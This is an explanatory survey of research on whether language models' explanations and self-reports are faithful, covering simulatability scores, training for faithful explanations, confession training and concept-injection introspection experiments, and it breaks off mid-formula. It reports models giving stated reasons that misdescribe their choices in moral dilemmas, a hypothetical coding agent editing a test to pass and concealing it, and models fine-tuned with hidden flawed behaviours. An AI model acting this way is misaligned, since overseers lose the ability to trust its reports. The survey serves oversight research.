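A doctor can test a model's explanation by removing or changing a factor in a patient's record and asking the model again. Suppose the model diagnosed heart disease and gave the patient's age as the main reason. If that explanation is true, making the patient 20 years younger should often change the diagnosis, while changing only the patient's blood sugar seldom should. A faithful explanation should therefore help people predict the model's answers to similar cases, a property researchers call simulatability.

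Outsiders can run this test on commercial models because it needs only questions and answers. It also works without planted hints. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that hint experiments become less informative as models learn to resist the hints. However, GPT-5.5 still followed simple hints in the tests by Dhoot and colleagues.

### A score based on prediction

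Mayne and colleagues turned the idea into a score. They call the model whose explanations they are testing the reference model, and they use a second model, the predictor, to stand in for the observer:

1. The reference model answers a question and explains its answer.
2. The researchers choose a second question that differs slightly from the first.
3. The predictor sees both questions and the reference model's first answer, and predicts its answer to the second.
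4. The predictor makes the prediction again, this time with the explanation as well.
5. The reference model answers the second question, and the researchers check both predictions.

The difference between the two accuracies is the simulatability gain. A predictor that is already right 95 per cent of the time can gain at most 5 points, so the researchers divide the gain by the room for improvement. They call the result normalised simulatability gain:

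*NSG* = (*accuracy with explanation* − *accuracy without*) / (1 − *accuracy without*)

If explanations raise a predictor's accuracy from 0.70 to 0.79, then

*NSG* = (0.79 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70) = 0.09 / 0.30 = 0.30

Out of 1,000 predictions, the number of errors falls from 300 to 210, so the explanations have removed a net 30 per cent of them. For example, they might have corrected 120 errors and caused 30 new ones. A score of 1 means that the explanations made every prediction right, and a negative score means that the predictor would have done better without them.

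The result depends heavily on which second question is chosen. Earlier researchers inserted random words or changed one fact at a time, which can produce impossible cases, such as a breast cancer patient in her thirties who went through menopause after 40. Mayne and colleagues instead paired existing records that differed in no more than two features. Six of their seven datasets contain such records, on heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer recurrence, employees leaving their jobs, income, and responses to a bank's marketing. The seventh contains generated dilemmas about self-driving cars. They took 1,000 pairs from each dataset and averaged the results over five predictors.

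Explanations from all 18 models tested improved accuracy, by 3.8 to 10.8 points, which gives an NSG of 11.0 to 36.5 per cent. The smallest model, Qwen 3 0.6B, had the lowest NSG, but another small model, Gemma 3 4B, had the highest. GPT-5.2 scored 34.7 per cent and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 28.4 per cent. Larger models did better within the Qwen 3 family, but size made no clear difference among the commercial models.

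For the Qwen 3 models, the researchers also gave predictors the raw chain of thought instead of the explanation. The chain of thought helped less, even though it feeds into the answer. It was also longer, averaging 722 words against 135, and the models were asked for the important factors only in the explanation. A short account written for a reader can therefore be more useful for predicting similar cases than the full chain of thought.

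Without an explanation, predictors forecast far too often that the answer would change, and some of the gain comes from correcting this error rather than from insight into the model. Gemma 3 27B, used as a predictor, wrongly predicted a change in 29.9 per cent of the cases where the answer stayed the same, and explanations cut this to 14.5 per cent. An explanation could have that effect just by making the first answer sound settled. The two most capable predictors also gained less from explanations, about 5 points of accuracy compared with 11 or 12 for the other three.

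### Explanations that misled every predictor

Explanations can improve predictions on average even if some of them do harm. Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors predicted the wrong answer after reading it. This happened in 5.8 per cent of cases for Gemini 3 Flash and 15.1 per cent for Qwen 3 0.6B. Most of the stronger models were between 6 and 9 per cent. The definition doesn't require the predictors to have been right before reading the explanation, so some of these explanations may have failed to correct a wrong prediction rather than caused one.

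In one case, the models' explanations clearly did mislead. In the scenario, a self-driving car's brakes have failed. If it continues straight, it will hit a barrier and kill the four men inside. If it swerves, it will kill four women who are crossing on a red signal. The men and women have the same occupations. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 both chose to continue straight, explaining that the number of deaths was equal and that a car should not actively steer into people.

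The researchers then swapped the sexes, so that the women were in the car and the men were crossing. The stated principle still favours going straight, but both models chose to swerve, so the men died in both versions. A reader could have predicted this by guessing that the models were sparing the women, but believing the explanation would have led to the wrong prediction.

Explanations were least useful on these moral dilemmas, where the average NSG was 6.0 per cent, compared with 42.8 per cent for diabetes. Gemma 3 12B's NSG on the dilemmas was −30.4 per cent. Developers train models to avoid appearing biased, and this training may encourage the models to misdescribe how they make moral choices.

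Bias was harder to find in the other data. In one income case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white female executive who had never married earned more than $50,000, and gave her occupation as the dominant factor. When the woman was black and divorced, it predicted that she earned less. Its explanation had mentioned neither race nor marital status, but because both had changed, it is unclear from this pair which of them mattered. Across all the income records, highly misleading explanations were no more common when race, sex or age changed than when they stayed the same. They were more common when education or occupation changed. Mayne and colleagues infer that the models mostly have trouble putting the relevant considerations into words, rather than systematically hiding bias. They also warn that an average like this may not be enough where a single failure would be serious.

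### Would another model's explanation do as well?

Mayne and colleagues tested whether any sensible explanation helps a predictor, regardless of its source. They replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer.

In one case, a saleswoman with a low salary had been at her company for less than two years. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that she would soon leave. GPT-5.2's explanation emphasised her short time in the job, and Sonnet 4.5's emphasised that her pay and position were low for someone of her age and education. In the second version, she had a postgraduate degree and had been there for three to five years. GPT-5.2 now predicted that she would stay, and Sonnet 4.5 still predicted that she would leave. All five predictors were right about each model's second answer when they had that model's own explanation, and wrong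 when they had the other model's.

Few cases were this clear-cut. The table gives the average NSG for the three best models in each family. The last column, calculated from the other two, is the share of the gain that remained after the swap.

| Family | Own explanation | Another model's explanation | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 91% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 95% |
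| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 88% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 93% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 92% |

A model's own explanation was better than an outsider's in every model family, and the differences are statistically reliable. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence of privileged access, the disputed idea that a model knows something about itself that outsiders do not. But about nine-tenths of the benefit came from explanations that an outsider could write from the question and the answer alone. The explanations therefore help people predict the model, but this benefit is weak evidence that the model was reporting on its own decision.

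### Answers that vary between runs

Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, doubt that altering a model's input is a sound way to test its explanations. A language model can give different answers to the same question on different runs, and removing a comma can change its answer. If a model changes its diagnosis when a researcher alters the patient's age, the cause could be the age, the wording or chance. They add that a model may ignore the altered input and answer from what it learned in training, and that artificial inputs may contain patterns it can exploit.

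Herrewijnen and colleagues exclude simulatability from their discussion, but the same objections apply to Mayne and colleagues' test because it also compares answers to different inputs.

Mayne and colleagues answer the objection about chance fairly well. They asked two models the questions many times and calculated how well a predictor would do if it always knew the model's most likely answer. For Qwen3-32B, such a predictor would reach an NSG of 77.8 per cent, compared with 35.6 per cent for the real explanations. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 91.0 and 34.9 per cent. Random variation therefore limits the score, but most of the shortfall has another cause.

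There is less evidence on the effect of prompt wording. For one model and three datasets, the researchers changed the role in the prompt, for example from a diagnosis assistant to a cardiologist, and the NSG stayed between 26 and 30 per cent. They did not test the tiny changes in wording that worry Herrewijnen and colleagues.

The objection still applies to a single decision. Each reference model answered each question once, so GPT-5.2 might not swerve again if given the same dilemma. An overseer investigating one suspicious answer would have to ask both versions several times. Repetition would also help with an explanation that the test cannot currently score. In another dilemma with equal deaths on both sides, GPT-5.2 said it had picked an option arbitrarily. If so, its choice should vary from run to run.

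### Reports that change when the situation does not

Szeider (2026), in *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, reversed the usual experiment by keeping a model's situation fixed, changing only the language around the model, and checking whether its report about itself stayed the same. A report that stays the same passes this test of semantic invariance.

He had four models, GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, submit data to a system that rejected every attempt and required something new each time. With every action, the model had to describe its state and rate its discomfort from 1 (at ease) to 7 (maximum distress). It could also use a tool described as clearing accumulated strain and returning it to a neutral state. The tool only sent back a message that the reset was complete.

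After the models used the tool, their discomfort ratings fell by an average of 1.17 points. In one run, Opus 4.5 went from "frustrated" to "cautiously optimistic", and its rating dropped from 5 to 3. Nothing had improved, and none of the study's 200 runs succeeded. A neutrally described tool that reported that the system was working produced smaller drops or none, so the ratings probably did not fall merely because the models had used the tool when their discomfort was at its peak.

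The tool's description had more influence than the message it returned. Szeider also told the models to ignore any language about strain and report only on their progress. The ratings of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 still fell after they used the tool, and Opus 4.5 stopped using it.

Szeider leaves open whether the models wrote whatever suited a story about relief, or whether the description changed something inside them, as a sugar pill can reduce a patient's pain, and they reported that change accurately. Either way, the ratings are weak evidence of how the task is going. The result has less bearing on explanations of answers than the paper's title suggests, because nobody asked the models to explain a decision. It matters more for developers who rely on a model's stated confidence. Szeider recommends sending the model an uninformative message such as "calibration complete" and checking whether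 its stated confidence rises.

### What prediction cannot show about mechanism

Claude 3.5 Haiku's claim that it adds by carrying the 1 is false, but this test would neither reward nor expose it. Someone who believed the claim would expect the model to get nearly every sum right, and would nearly always be correct. A predictor can work out the sums without the explanation, though, so the NSG would be close to zero.

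The difficulty is general, because the score depends only on the model's answers. One model might add up points for each risk factor while another compares the patient with cases it remembers from training. If their answers change in the same cases, the same explanation gets the same score for both models, although it describes at most one of them. The score also cannot show that an explanation is grounded, because a lucky guess at the deciding factor predicts the model's answers as well as a report caused by the decision does.

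A predictor may also succeed without using the explanation. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) studied programs that sort texts into classes, such as one that infers a person's occupation from a short biography. Language models had to predict the programs' output with the help of explanations produced by other methods. The program was wrong in half of the test cases, so a predictor that always gave the true class would score 0.5. Yet on several datasets, predictors that saw only a description of the task and the names of the classes scored above 0.7. They evidently made many of the same mistakes as the program, and explanations changed their predictions little.

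The content of the explanations sometimes made no difference to predictors' scores. For biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method presented words about teeth and dental degrees as evidence that someone was a dentist, while another presented words about professors and scholarship as evidence that someone was not. Predictors scored 0.712 with either method.

An earlier remedy was to replace the class names with labels such as "Class_1", so that predictors would have to rely on the explanations. Poché and colleagues found that the best explanation was then one that revealed which label stood for which class and contained no information about how the program made its decisions.

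Mayne and colleagues avoid part of this problem by subtracting the predictor's score without the explanation from its score with it. But they cannot tell whether the remaining gain comes from the stated reasons or from something else in the text, such as how confident it sounds. To find out what happened inside the model, researchers still have to intervene on its activations.

### Rewarding a model for naming what changed its answer

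Explanations can improve without anyone rewarding them. Mayne and colleagues tested the open model Olmo 3, using versions its developers released from each stage of training. The NSG of its explanations stayed flat or fell while it learned to predict text, then rose while the developers trained it as an assistant, reaching 34.3 per cent in the largest model.

Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, trained models on faithfulness directly. In their example, Jordan stays late at the office to finish a colleague's report, and the model has to say why. It answers that Jordan wants to be helpful. The researchers then insert one word, so that Jordan "secretly" stays late. If the model now answers that Jordan wants to take the credit, the word changed its decision, and a faithful explanation should mention it. If the answer stays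 the same, the explanation should leave the word out. The reward follows directly:

| | Explanation mentions the word | Explanation omits it |
|---|---|---|
| The word changed the answer | 1 | 0 |
| The word did not change the answer | 0 | 1 |

During training, the model receives the altered question together with its own answer and writes several explanations, which a program scores for reinforcement learning. Nobody can write the correct explanations in advance, because a word that changes one model's answer may not change another's.

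The researchers measured success with a correlation called Phi-CCT. Let *I* be 1 if the insertion changed the answer and 0 if not, and let *M* be 1 if the explanation mentions it and 0 if not. Then

*Phi-CCT* = *correlation*(*I*, *M*)

taken over the whole test set, in which half of the insertions had changed the answer. A model that mentioned every insertion, or none, would gain nothing by it. One that mentioned the insertion in 83 of 100 cases where it mattered, and in 17 of 100 where it did not, would score 0.83 − 0.17 = 0.66.

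Cheah and colleagues trained two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B, which had scored close to zero. After training with inserted words, Llama scored 0.536 and Qwen 0.404. After training with opinions, such as a teacher's belief that the answer is A, they scored 0.664 and 0.607. The paper gives the same two scores for another experiment with opinions, so one pair may be a mistake.

That other experiment shows why the choice of training method matters. The researchers trained the models on labelled examples to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their decision. They became fairly good at this, scoring 0.537 and 0.552 for inserted words. But when the models had to explain their answers freely, they often failed to mention the influence and wrote that the word had not affected their decision.

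Cheah and colleagues determined which insertions mattered by testing each model before training, but a weakness of their method is that they did not update these influence labels as the model changed. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the model's decisions moving towards the old labels rather than from better explanations. The researchers acknowledge this but did not measure how far the decisions had moved.

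### Explanations that follow a change in behaviour

Old labels might be expected to teach a model to describe its former self. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, found that this need not happen. They gave Qwen3-8B exam questions containing a hint, and trained it to say whether its answer would change without the hint, and to what. The correct responses came from the model's behaviour before training and stayed fixed. The training minimised a sum of two terms:

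*loss* = *error in the explanations* + λ × *departure from the original answers*

The second term discourages the model from changing how it answers ordinary questions, and λ sets how strongly. The answers still drifted somewhat. For example, a model that originally answered A with the hint and B without it might answer B in both cases after training. The question would still be labeled as one where removing the hint changes the answer, which would no longer be true.

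Where the old labels and the new behaviour disagreed, the model's explanations matched the new behaviour 79 per cent of the time. Guo and colleagues call this introspective coupling, and they also saw it in two other tasks. In one, the model judged people in stories from an internet forum, and it might be kinder if the story was in the first person. Its explanations matched the new behaviour in 82 per cent of the disagreements. In the other, the model decided whether to refuse a request from someone with a stated role, and the figure was 63 per cent. When the researchers set λ to zero, the behaviour drifted further, and the explanations matched the old behaviour better than the new.

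In one experiment, the researchers updated the labels at every step to match the model's current behaviour, but deliberately made a fixed share of them wrong. Coupling appeared when at least 70 per cent of the labels were right. At 60 per cent or below, the explanations stopped matching either the old or the new behaviour. Yet coupling still appeared when all the labels came from a different model, Llama 3.1 8B, whose labels had agreed with Qwen's on only 53 per cent of the examples. Random errors may disrupt coupling more than consistent differences between models do. The explanations were less accurate with Llama's labels, matching the model's own behaviour 69 per cent of the time instead of 88.

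Guo and colleagues then trained the model to give particular answers to nonsense questions while the explanation training continued, without ever showing it explanations for those answers. The model correctly described the effect of a hint 90.5 per cent of the time on these questions and 79.8 per cent of the time on nonsense questions it had never seen. A second model, which had the same explanation training but had not learned the nonsense answers, predicted the first model's behaviour no better than chance.

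This comes close to testing whether the model's reports are grounded. Guo and colleagues also looked for a direct link between the model's answers and its explanations by copying activations from one question to another at many points in the network. Copies that shifted the answer also tended to shift the explanation, with a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 in the model trained with λ at zero. The explanation therefore seems to reuse some of the computation that produces the answer.

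The skill is narrow. The model predicts what it would answer if a known hint were missing. It does not have to identify what influenced its answer, as Cheah and colleagues' models did, or give reasons. Each model also learned only one task.

### Confessions

Both kinds of training require researchers to know which factor to change. In December 2025, Joglekar, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI tried a broader approach in *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*. They had a model write a second report after its answer, stating where it had failed to follow its instructions. They rewarded this confession only for honesty, and it did not affect the reward for the answer.

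The separation matters because a model that loses reward by admitting a fault will learn to hide it. Suppose a coding agent makes a failing test pass by editing the test. If the scoring program misses the edit, the agent keeps its reward for the code and can earn a second reward by admitting the edit in its confession. Joglekar and colleagues hypothesize that telling the truth is the easiest way to earn the second reward, since a lie has to be consistent with everything else in the record.

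A person or another model still has to judge whether the confession is honest. If the judge also misses the edited test, a confession that everything went well earns the reward, and training teaches the agent to repeat it. Unlike an explanation, a confession covers what the model did and whether that was allowed, which an investigator can often check against a log. It doesn't have to reveal what drove a decision. Herbert's hiring program could have ranked April low because of her race and still honestly report that it had followed every instruction, if nothing in the program represented this as a fault.

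### Does training improve more than the score?

When researchers train a model to score higher on a test of its explanations, it may learn to raise its score without becoming better at explaining what influenced its answers. For example, a model trained to mention words inserted into its input could learn to mention odd adverbs but leave out everything else that influences it. Researchers can check for this by looking for signs of cheating in the explanations and by testing the model on kinds of cases that were not in its training.

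Cheah and colleagues did both. Their models had not learned to copy large parts of the question to include the inserted word. They wrote shorter explanations, especially when they judged that the insertion had no effect. Shorter explanations are less likely to mention something irrelevant, but they can also leave out context that an overseer would want. On new sets of questions with the same kind of insertion, the models did as well as before, with scores of up to 0.691. They mostly failed on a new kind of insertion. Llama, trained on inserted words, showed some transfer, scoring 0.178 when the influence was someone's opinion. Qwen showed none, and neither model transferred from opinions to inserted words.

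Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, trained larger models on the predictive test, applied to the chain of thought. A second model read the chain and predicted how the first would answer an altered question. If the prediction was wrong, the first model rewrote its chain until the prediction was correct, and was then trained on the rewritten version. In one setting, the altered question left out a cue such as a professor's opinion. In the other, it could be any related question, for example one about a mixture of gases instead of minerals.

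The monitor's score in the first setting combines how often it catches a real influence with how often it avoids a false alarm:

*score* = √(*share of real influences caught* × *share of harmless cues cleared*)

Training raised this score by about 35 points, but it raised accuracy on the general questions by only about 2 points. One likely reason is that a single sentence can describe a cue's effect, whereas to predict a model's answers to related questions, a reader needs to know the standards the model applies across the whole subject. Hase and Potts did not train the models to resist the cues, so a model that defers to professors may still do so, but its chain of thought should now include this influence.

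The models had learned to report when someone's opinion in favour of an answer influenced them, but this did not make them better at reporting the influence of opinions against an answer. An overseer worried about a particular influence therefore has to test for it, even in a model that scores well on others.

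## Can a model observe its own internal states and report them?

An overseer who tests a model for a hidden influence has to think of that influence first. A model that could observe its own activations might report an influence that nobody had thought of.

We can't find out whether a model observes its own internal states by asking it, because it could have learned to describe an inner life from its training text, just as Claude may have learned to describe carrying the 1 when adding. Even a true statement, such as that it is a language model, may come from that text and not from observing itself.

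*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026), which Anthropic first published in October 2025, sets out four conditions for real introspection. A model's report must be accurate and must depend causally on the state it describes. These two conditions correspond to being faithful and grounded. The influence must also stay inside the network, because a model that keeps writing about bread could work out that it is preoccupied with bread by reading its own text. Finally, the model must represent the fact that it is in the state before it reports it. Suppose researchers stimulate a model so that it tends to write the word "love", and then ask what it is thinking about. It might begin "I am thinking about", as anyone would, and then write "love" because of the stimulation. The sentence would be true, but it would fail the last condition because the model would not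 have registered anything about itself.

### Injecting a concept

Lindsey's experiment, concept injection, puts a known state into the model and checks whether the model reports it:

1. **Build the vector.** The experimenter prompts the model with "Tell me about bread", records its activations at one layer just before it replies, and subtracts the average activations for many other words. The remaining list of numbers, or vector, stands for bread.
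2. **Add it.** In a new conversation, the experimenter tells the model that someone may inject a thought into its network, and adds the vector to its activations.
3. **Ask.** The model has to say whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about.
4. **Compare.** The experimenter asks the same question in runs without an injection.

If *h* is the model's activations at the chosen layer, *v* the vector and α the strength of the injection, the second step is

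*h*′ = *h* + α*v*

A run counted as a success only if the model gave a coherent answer, reported detecting a thought, and named the right concept. The report had to come before any mention of the concept, so that the model could not have inferred the injection from its own words.

The best models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, succeeded about 20 per cent of the time when a vector was injected about two-thirds of the way through the layers at a suitable strength. In 100 runs without an injection, none of the commercial Claude models claimed to detect one. In one successful run, the injected vector came from comparing text in capital letters with ordinary text, and Opus 4.1 reported a thought related to loudness or shouting.

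Failures were more common. After an injection of "ocean", the model denied detecting anything and then remarked that the ocean was calm. Weak injections often had no visible effect, while strong ones dominated the answer or made it incoherent. Even in successful runs, Lindsey could check only whether the model detected the injection and named the right concept. Opus 4.1 also described how the thoughts felt, and Lindsey warns that it may have made up these details.

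Lindsey tested whether injections simply make a model more likely to answer yes by asking unrelated questions whose answer is no. The injections did not produce more yes-answers. A model might also claim to detect a thought because this lets it talk about the concept. However, Opus 4.1 still detected the injection in 18 per cent of 50 runs when the prompt invited it to discuss a concept of its choice if it detected nothing.

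### Detecting without knowing what

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment on two large open-weight models with 821 concepts. They scored detection and naming separately and excluded incoherent answers from the rates. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B detected up to 53.9 per cent of injections and correctly named up to 13.9 per cent, depending on the layer. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B detected up to 31.7 per cent and correctly named up to 12.9 per cent. Neither model reported an injection when there was none, but there were only 30 such runs for Qwen and 50 for Llama.

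When the models guessed wrong, they tended to name common, concrete and pleasant things, whatever concept had been injected. Qwen named a specific wrong concept 4,733 times, and 74.8 per cent of those guesses were "apple". Apple was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3 per cent. If the models had partial access to the injected concept, their mistakes should have been related to it, such as "cake" for bread. When simply told to name a word, Qwen chooses "apple" with a probability of 97 per cent.

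Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models sense that something is odd but not what it is. On this view, they name the right concept mainly because the injected vector keeps pushing them to write about it. Two further experiments support this:

- The standard prompt includes a short reply from the model, "Ok". Replacing it with the injected word raised correct naming in Qwen by up to 17.7 points, but detection by at most 11.4.
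- Stopping the injection just before the model answered left Qwen's detection rate almost unchanged. It mentioned the right concept much less often, at least when the injection was in the middle or later layers.

They compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's account of people, who may notice a real change in themselves and then invent an explanation for it.

Injecting a vector can make a model agree to strange claims, so a yes does not by itself show that the model detected anything. After an injection, Qwen agreed in 29 per cent of runs that it felt as though it had hands. Asked in the same format whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow's mind, it said yes in 16.3 per cent of coherent runs, but it always said no without an injection. Lederman and Mahowald still believe that the model detects something, because at the layers they focused on, it said yes to the real question more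 often than to any of the absurd ones.

They have withdrawn a stronger claim, that Qwen's reports were evidence of direct access to its own state. At some layers, Qwen had reported injections into itself far more often than injections into another model, but the question about the other model came in a much longer prompt. When they put the question about Qwen itself into a similarly long prompt, its detection rate fell too.

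### Why a model may deny what it detects

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for the components responsible, mainly in Google's Gemma 3 27B. They found that detecting an injection and naming it rely on largely separate mechanisms, and that naming happens in later layers. This fits the behaviour Lederman and Mahowald observed.

The model answers "No" by default because a group of features in the later layers promotes that answer when nothing unusual is happening. Many features just after the point of injection respond to disturbances, each most strongly to those in a particular direction, and together they weaken the features that promote "No". If those features are weakened enough, the model can answer "Yes". When the team restored the strongest "No" features to their normal activity during an injection, the detection rate fell from 39.5 to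 10.1 per cent.

A model that has only learned to predict text does not have this ability. The early version of Gemma reported detecting a thought in about 40 per cent of runs, whether or not one had been injected. The developers of another model, OLMo-3.1-32B, released versions from each stage of its training, which let Macar and colleagues see when the ability appeared. After OLMo had learned to imitate good responses, it reported detections 11.5 percentage points more often in runs without an injection than in runs with one. After the next stage, preference training, in which a model is shown two responses to the same request and trained to favour the better one, it detected injections 9.8 points more often than it raised false alarms. No particular topic in the training data was essential. The comparison between responses seems to have mattered, though it is unclear why it would teach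 a model to detect disturbances in its activations.

Training can also hide the ability, because developers often teach models to deny having thoughts or internal states. When Macar and colleagues counteracted this, the models reported many more injections, with some increase in false alarms. A model's denial is therefore weak evidence that it detected nothing, since the denial may reflect what developers taught it to say about itself.

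In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap between activations and answers. They injected a concept while Qwen2.5-Coder-32B processed the first part of a conversation, then stopped the injection and asked the model about it. The text was the same in every run, so the model could detect the injection only from activations stored earlier. By default, the injection raised the probability of "yes" from 0.2 to only 0.3 per cent. But when the researchers applied the model's output step to its middle and later layers, to read out an answer at each point, "yes" was far more likely. The signal peaked near layer 60 of 64 and then weakened sharply before the answer.

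The answer also changed when the prompt included a document explaining how a model might have access to its earlier states. The probability of "yes" was then 39.9 per cent with an injection and 0.8 per cent without. However, the same document lowered Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy from 75.2 to 37.9 per cent. With Qwen, a vaguely worded question preceded by meaningless filler text worked best, at 84 per cent. An overseer who asks a model about its internal state may therefore get a different answer by adding irrelevant text to the prompt.

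These results also suggest that models may know something about the content of an injection. Qwen's late layers, given a list of nine concepts and the most favourable prompt, identified "programming" 99.9 per cent of the time and "death" 89 per cent, but never "cats" or "bread". Lederman and Mahowald reply that a trace of the concept can remain in the network and influence the model's choice without the model recognising it as a fact about itself.

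### Is this introspection or an alarm?

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that concept injection cannot show that a model monitors its own states. In Lindsey's runs, altering the activations also made the model's state unusual, so a model that responded to anything unusual would pass. They added runs in which they left the activations alone but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, which had passed the original test, often reported injected thoughts in these runs. When the models had to choose between an altered prompt, altered activations and no change, Llama scored close to chance and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had changed.

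Lindsey found that Claude models could repeat a sentence word for word while also naming a concept injected into their activations for that sentence, so those models could keep the injected concept apart from the text they had read. But copying a sentence is easier than working out why an internal state is unusual. Singh and colleagues could not run their test on Claude because outsiders have no access to its activations.

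Their deeper objection would remain even if a model passed. They imagine a program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever some internal quantity exceeds a threshold. Its reports could be right every time, and they would be grounded, but the program would not represent anything about its own thinking. To distinguish such an alarm from self-monitoring, researchers need to study the mechanism as well as the answers. The mechanism that Macar and colleagues found is more elaborate than a single threshold, though it could still be an alarm. The difference will matter less to overseers than to philosophers, because an alarm that reliably reported tampering would be useful whether or not it counted as introspection.

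Small models do not seem able to tell reliably even whether their internal states have been altered. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) altered the computation of eight open-weight models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters and asked them whether anything had changed. Across 78,000 measurements, none did better than chance. A probe trained on the same activations could tell altered runs from unaltered ones with 95.8 per cent accuracy in one model and 75.0 per cent in another. Qwen2.5-7B always gave the same answer, but it was less confident when its computation had been altered. Ferrara concludes that overseers will do better to read the activations than to ask the model. Only overseers with access to the activations can do this. The larger models in the other studies also did better than these small ones.

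Training can teach a model to name concepts injected into its activations. In *Training Introspective Behavior*, Rivera (2025) tested DeepSeek-7B, which named the injected concept in only one of 240 runs before training. After training on 40 concepts, it correctly named 17 of 20 new ones at the best injection strength and raised no false alarms in 60 runs without an injection. The training had rewarded the exact sentence "I detect an injected thought about" followed by the concept. Rivera acknowledges that the model may only have learned to translate activation patterns into words.

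### Reporting a learned decision rule

Someone overseeing a model that ranks job applicants wants to know how much experience, education or postcode affects its rankings. These tendencies are stored in the network's weights and are always present, unlike the vectors injected in experiments, so they require a different test.

Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Tell Me About Yourself*, trained models on examples of risky economic choices that never described the choices as risky. The models could afterwards describe themselves as risk-seeking. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, asked for numbers instead of a general tendency. They invented 100 decision-makers, such as a Macbeth who is buying a flat, and gave each one random weights between −100 and 100 for five attributes of the options. The decision-maker prefers the option with the higher score:

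*score* = Σ *weight* × *value*

where the values are put on a common scale and the sum runs over the five attributes.

For example, suppose Macbeth's weights are 80 for ceiling height and −40 for floor area, and two flats are otherwise equal. Flat A has values of 0.9 for height and 0.5 for area, so it scores 72 − 20 = 52. Flat B has values of 0.2 and 1.0 and scores 16 − 40 = −24, so Macbeth chooses flat A.

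GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini saw 50 such choices for each decision-maker but never the weights. They then made new choices, from which the researchers estimated the weights they were actually using. In separate conversations, the models had to state how heavily they weighed each attribute. They could not look back at their choices, and because the weights were random, common sense would not help. The table shows how well the stated weights correlated with the weights in use, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation:

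| | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Before learning the choices | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After learning the choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After further training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The models had therefore learned something about their own decision rules that nobody had told them. A correlation of 0.54 is still modest, since the reports account for only about 29 per cent of the variation in the weights. The further training used half of the decision-makers, and the scores come from the other half. The training also improved the models' reports about preferences that the researchers had not implanted, which matters more for ordinary use.

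Plunkett and colleagues do not claim that the models observed their own decisions while making them. Learning to choose like Macbeth may also have taught the models to describe Macbeth. If these two abilities rest on separate changes in the network, the reports would be faithful but not grounded.

### Looking for a common cause

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, looked inside a model to see whether its decisions and reports had a common cause. They trained Qwen3-32B on choices of the same kind and measured faithfulness as the correlation between the weights it used in its choices and the weights it stated. After 1,000 training steps, its choices had a correlation of 0.82 with the intended preferences, but its faithfulness was only 0.25. After 3,000 steps, the first figure had risen to 0.92 and faithfulness to 0.83, although the model had never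 been trained on reports.

Between these points, the learned preferences seem to have moved to earlier layers. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that the parts of the network that put information into words could then use those preferences. They tested this on the smaller Qwen3-14B, which could not report its preferences faithfully when they trained all 40 of its layers but did much better when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20.

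For their main test, they made 32 pairs of models. Each pair learned the preferences of one new character, and both models chose well, but only one reported its preferences faithfully. The new learning was in an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a model whose original weights stay fixed. The researchers estimated how much each part of the adapter contributed to the model's choices, and did the same for its reports. They compared the two lists of contributions, *d* for decisions and *r* for reports, by a standard measure:

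*attribution similarity* = (*d* · *r*) / (|*d*| |*r*|)

The similarity score is 1 if the same parts of the model matter in the same proportions to its decisions and its reports, and 0 if the two sets of proportions are unrelated. It averaged 0.34 for the faithful models and 0.08 for the unfaithful ones. Reports depended most on layer 38 in both groups. Decisions also depended most on layer 38 in the faithful models, but on layer 49 in the unfaithful ones.

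This measure tests grounding more directly than comparing answers does, and people can use it without understanding the report. But it distinguishes groups of models better than individual models, because scores varied widely among the faithful models and some overlapped with those of the unfaithful ones. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that a faithful model with a low score might be reporting correctly without drawing on the process behind its decisions. Their task was also very simple, with five attributes and a rule that only adds them up. A common cause may be harder to find when a decision depends on thousands of interacting considerations.

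### Adding a module for self-report

The nearest thing a language model has to MYCIN's explanation program is an introspection adapter. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained one to make other versions of a model describe what they had learned. They gave hundreds of copies of Llama 3.3 70B further training, called fine-tuning, so that each had a known behaviour. One copy, for example, played down fire risks, and another introduced errors only when asked to correct spelling.

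*Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) writes each copy as

θᵢ = θ₀ + τᵢ

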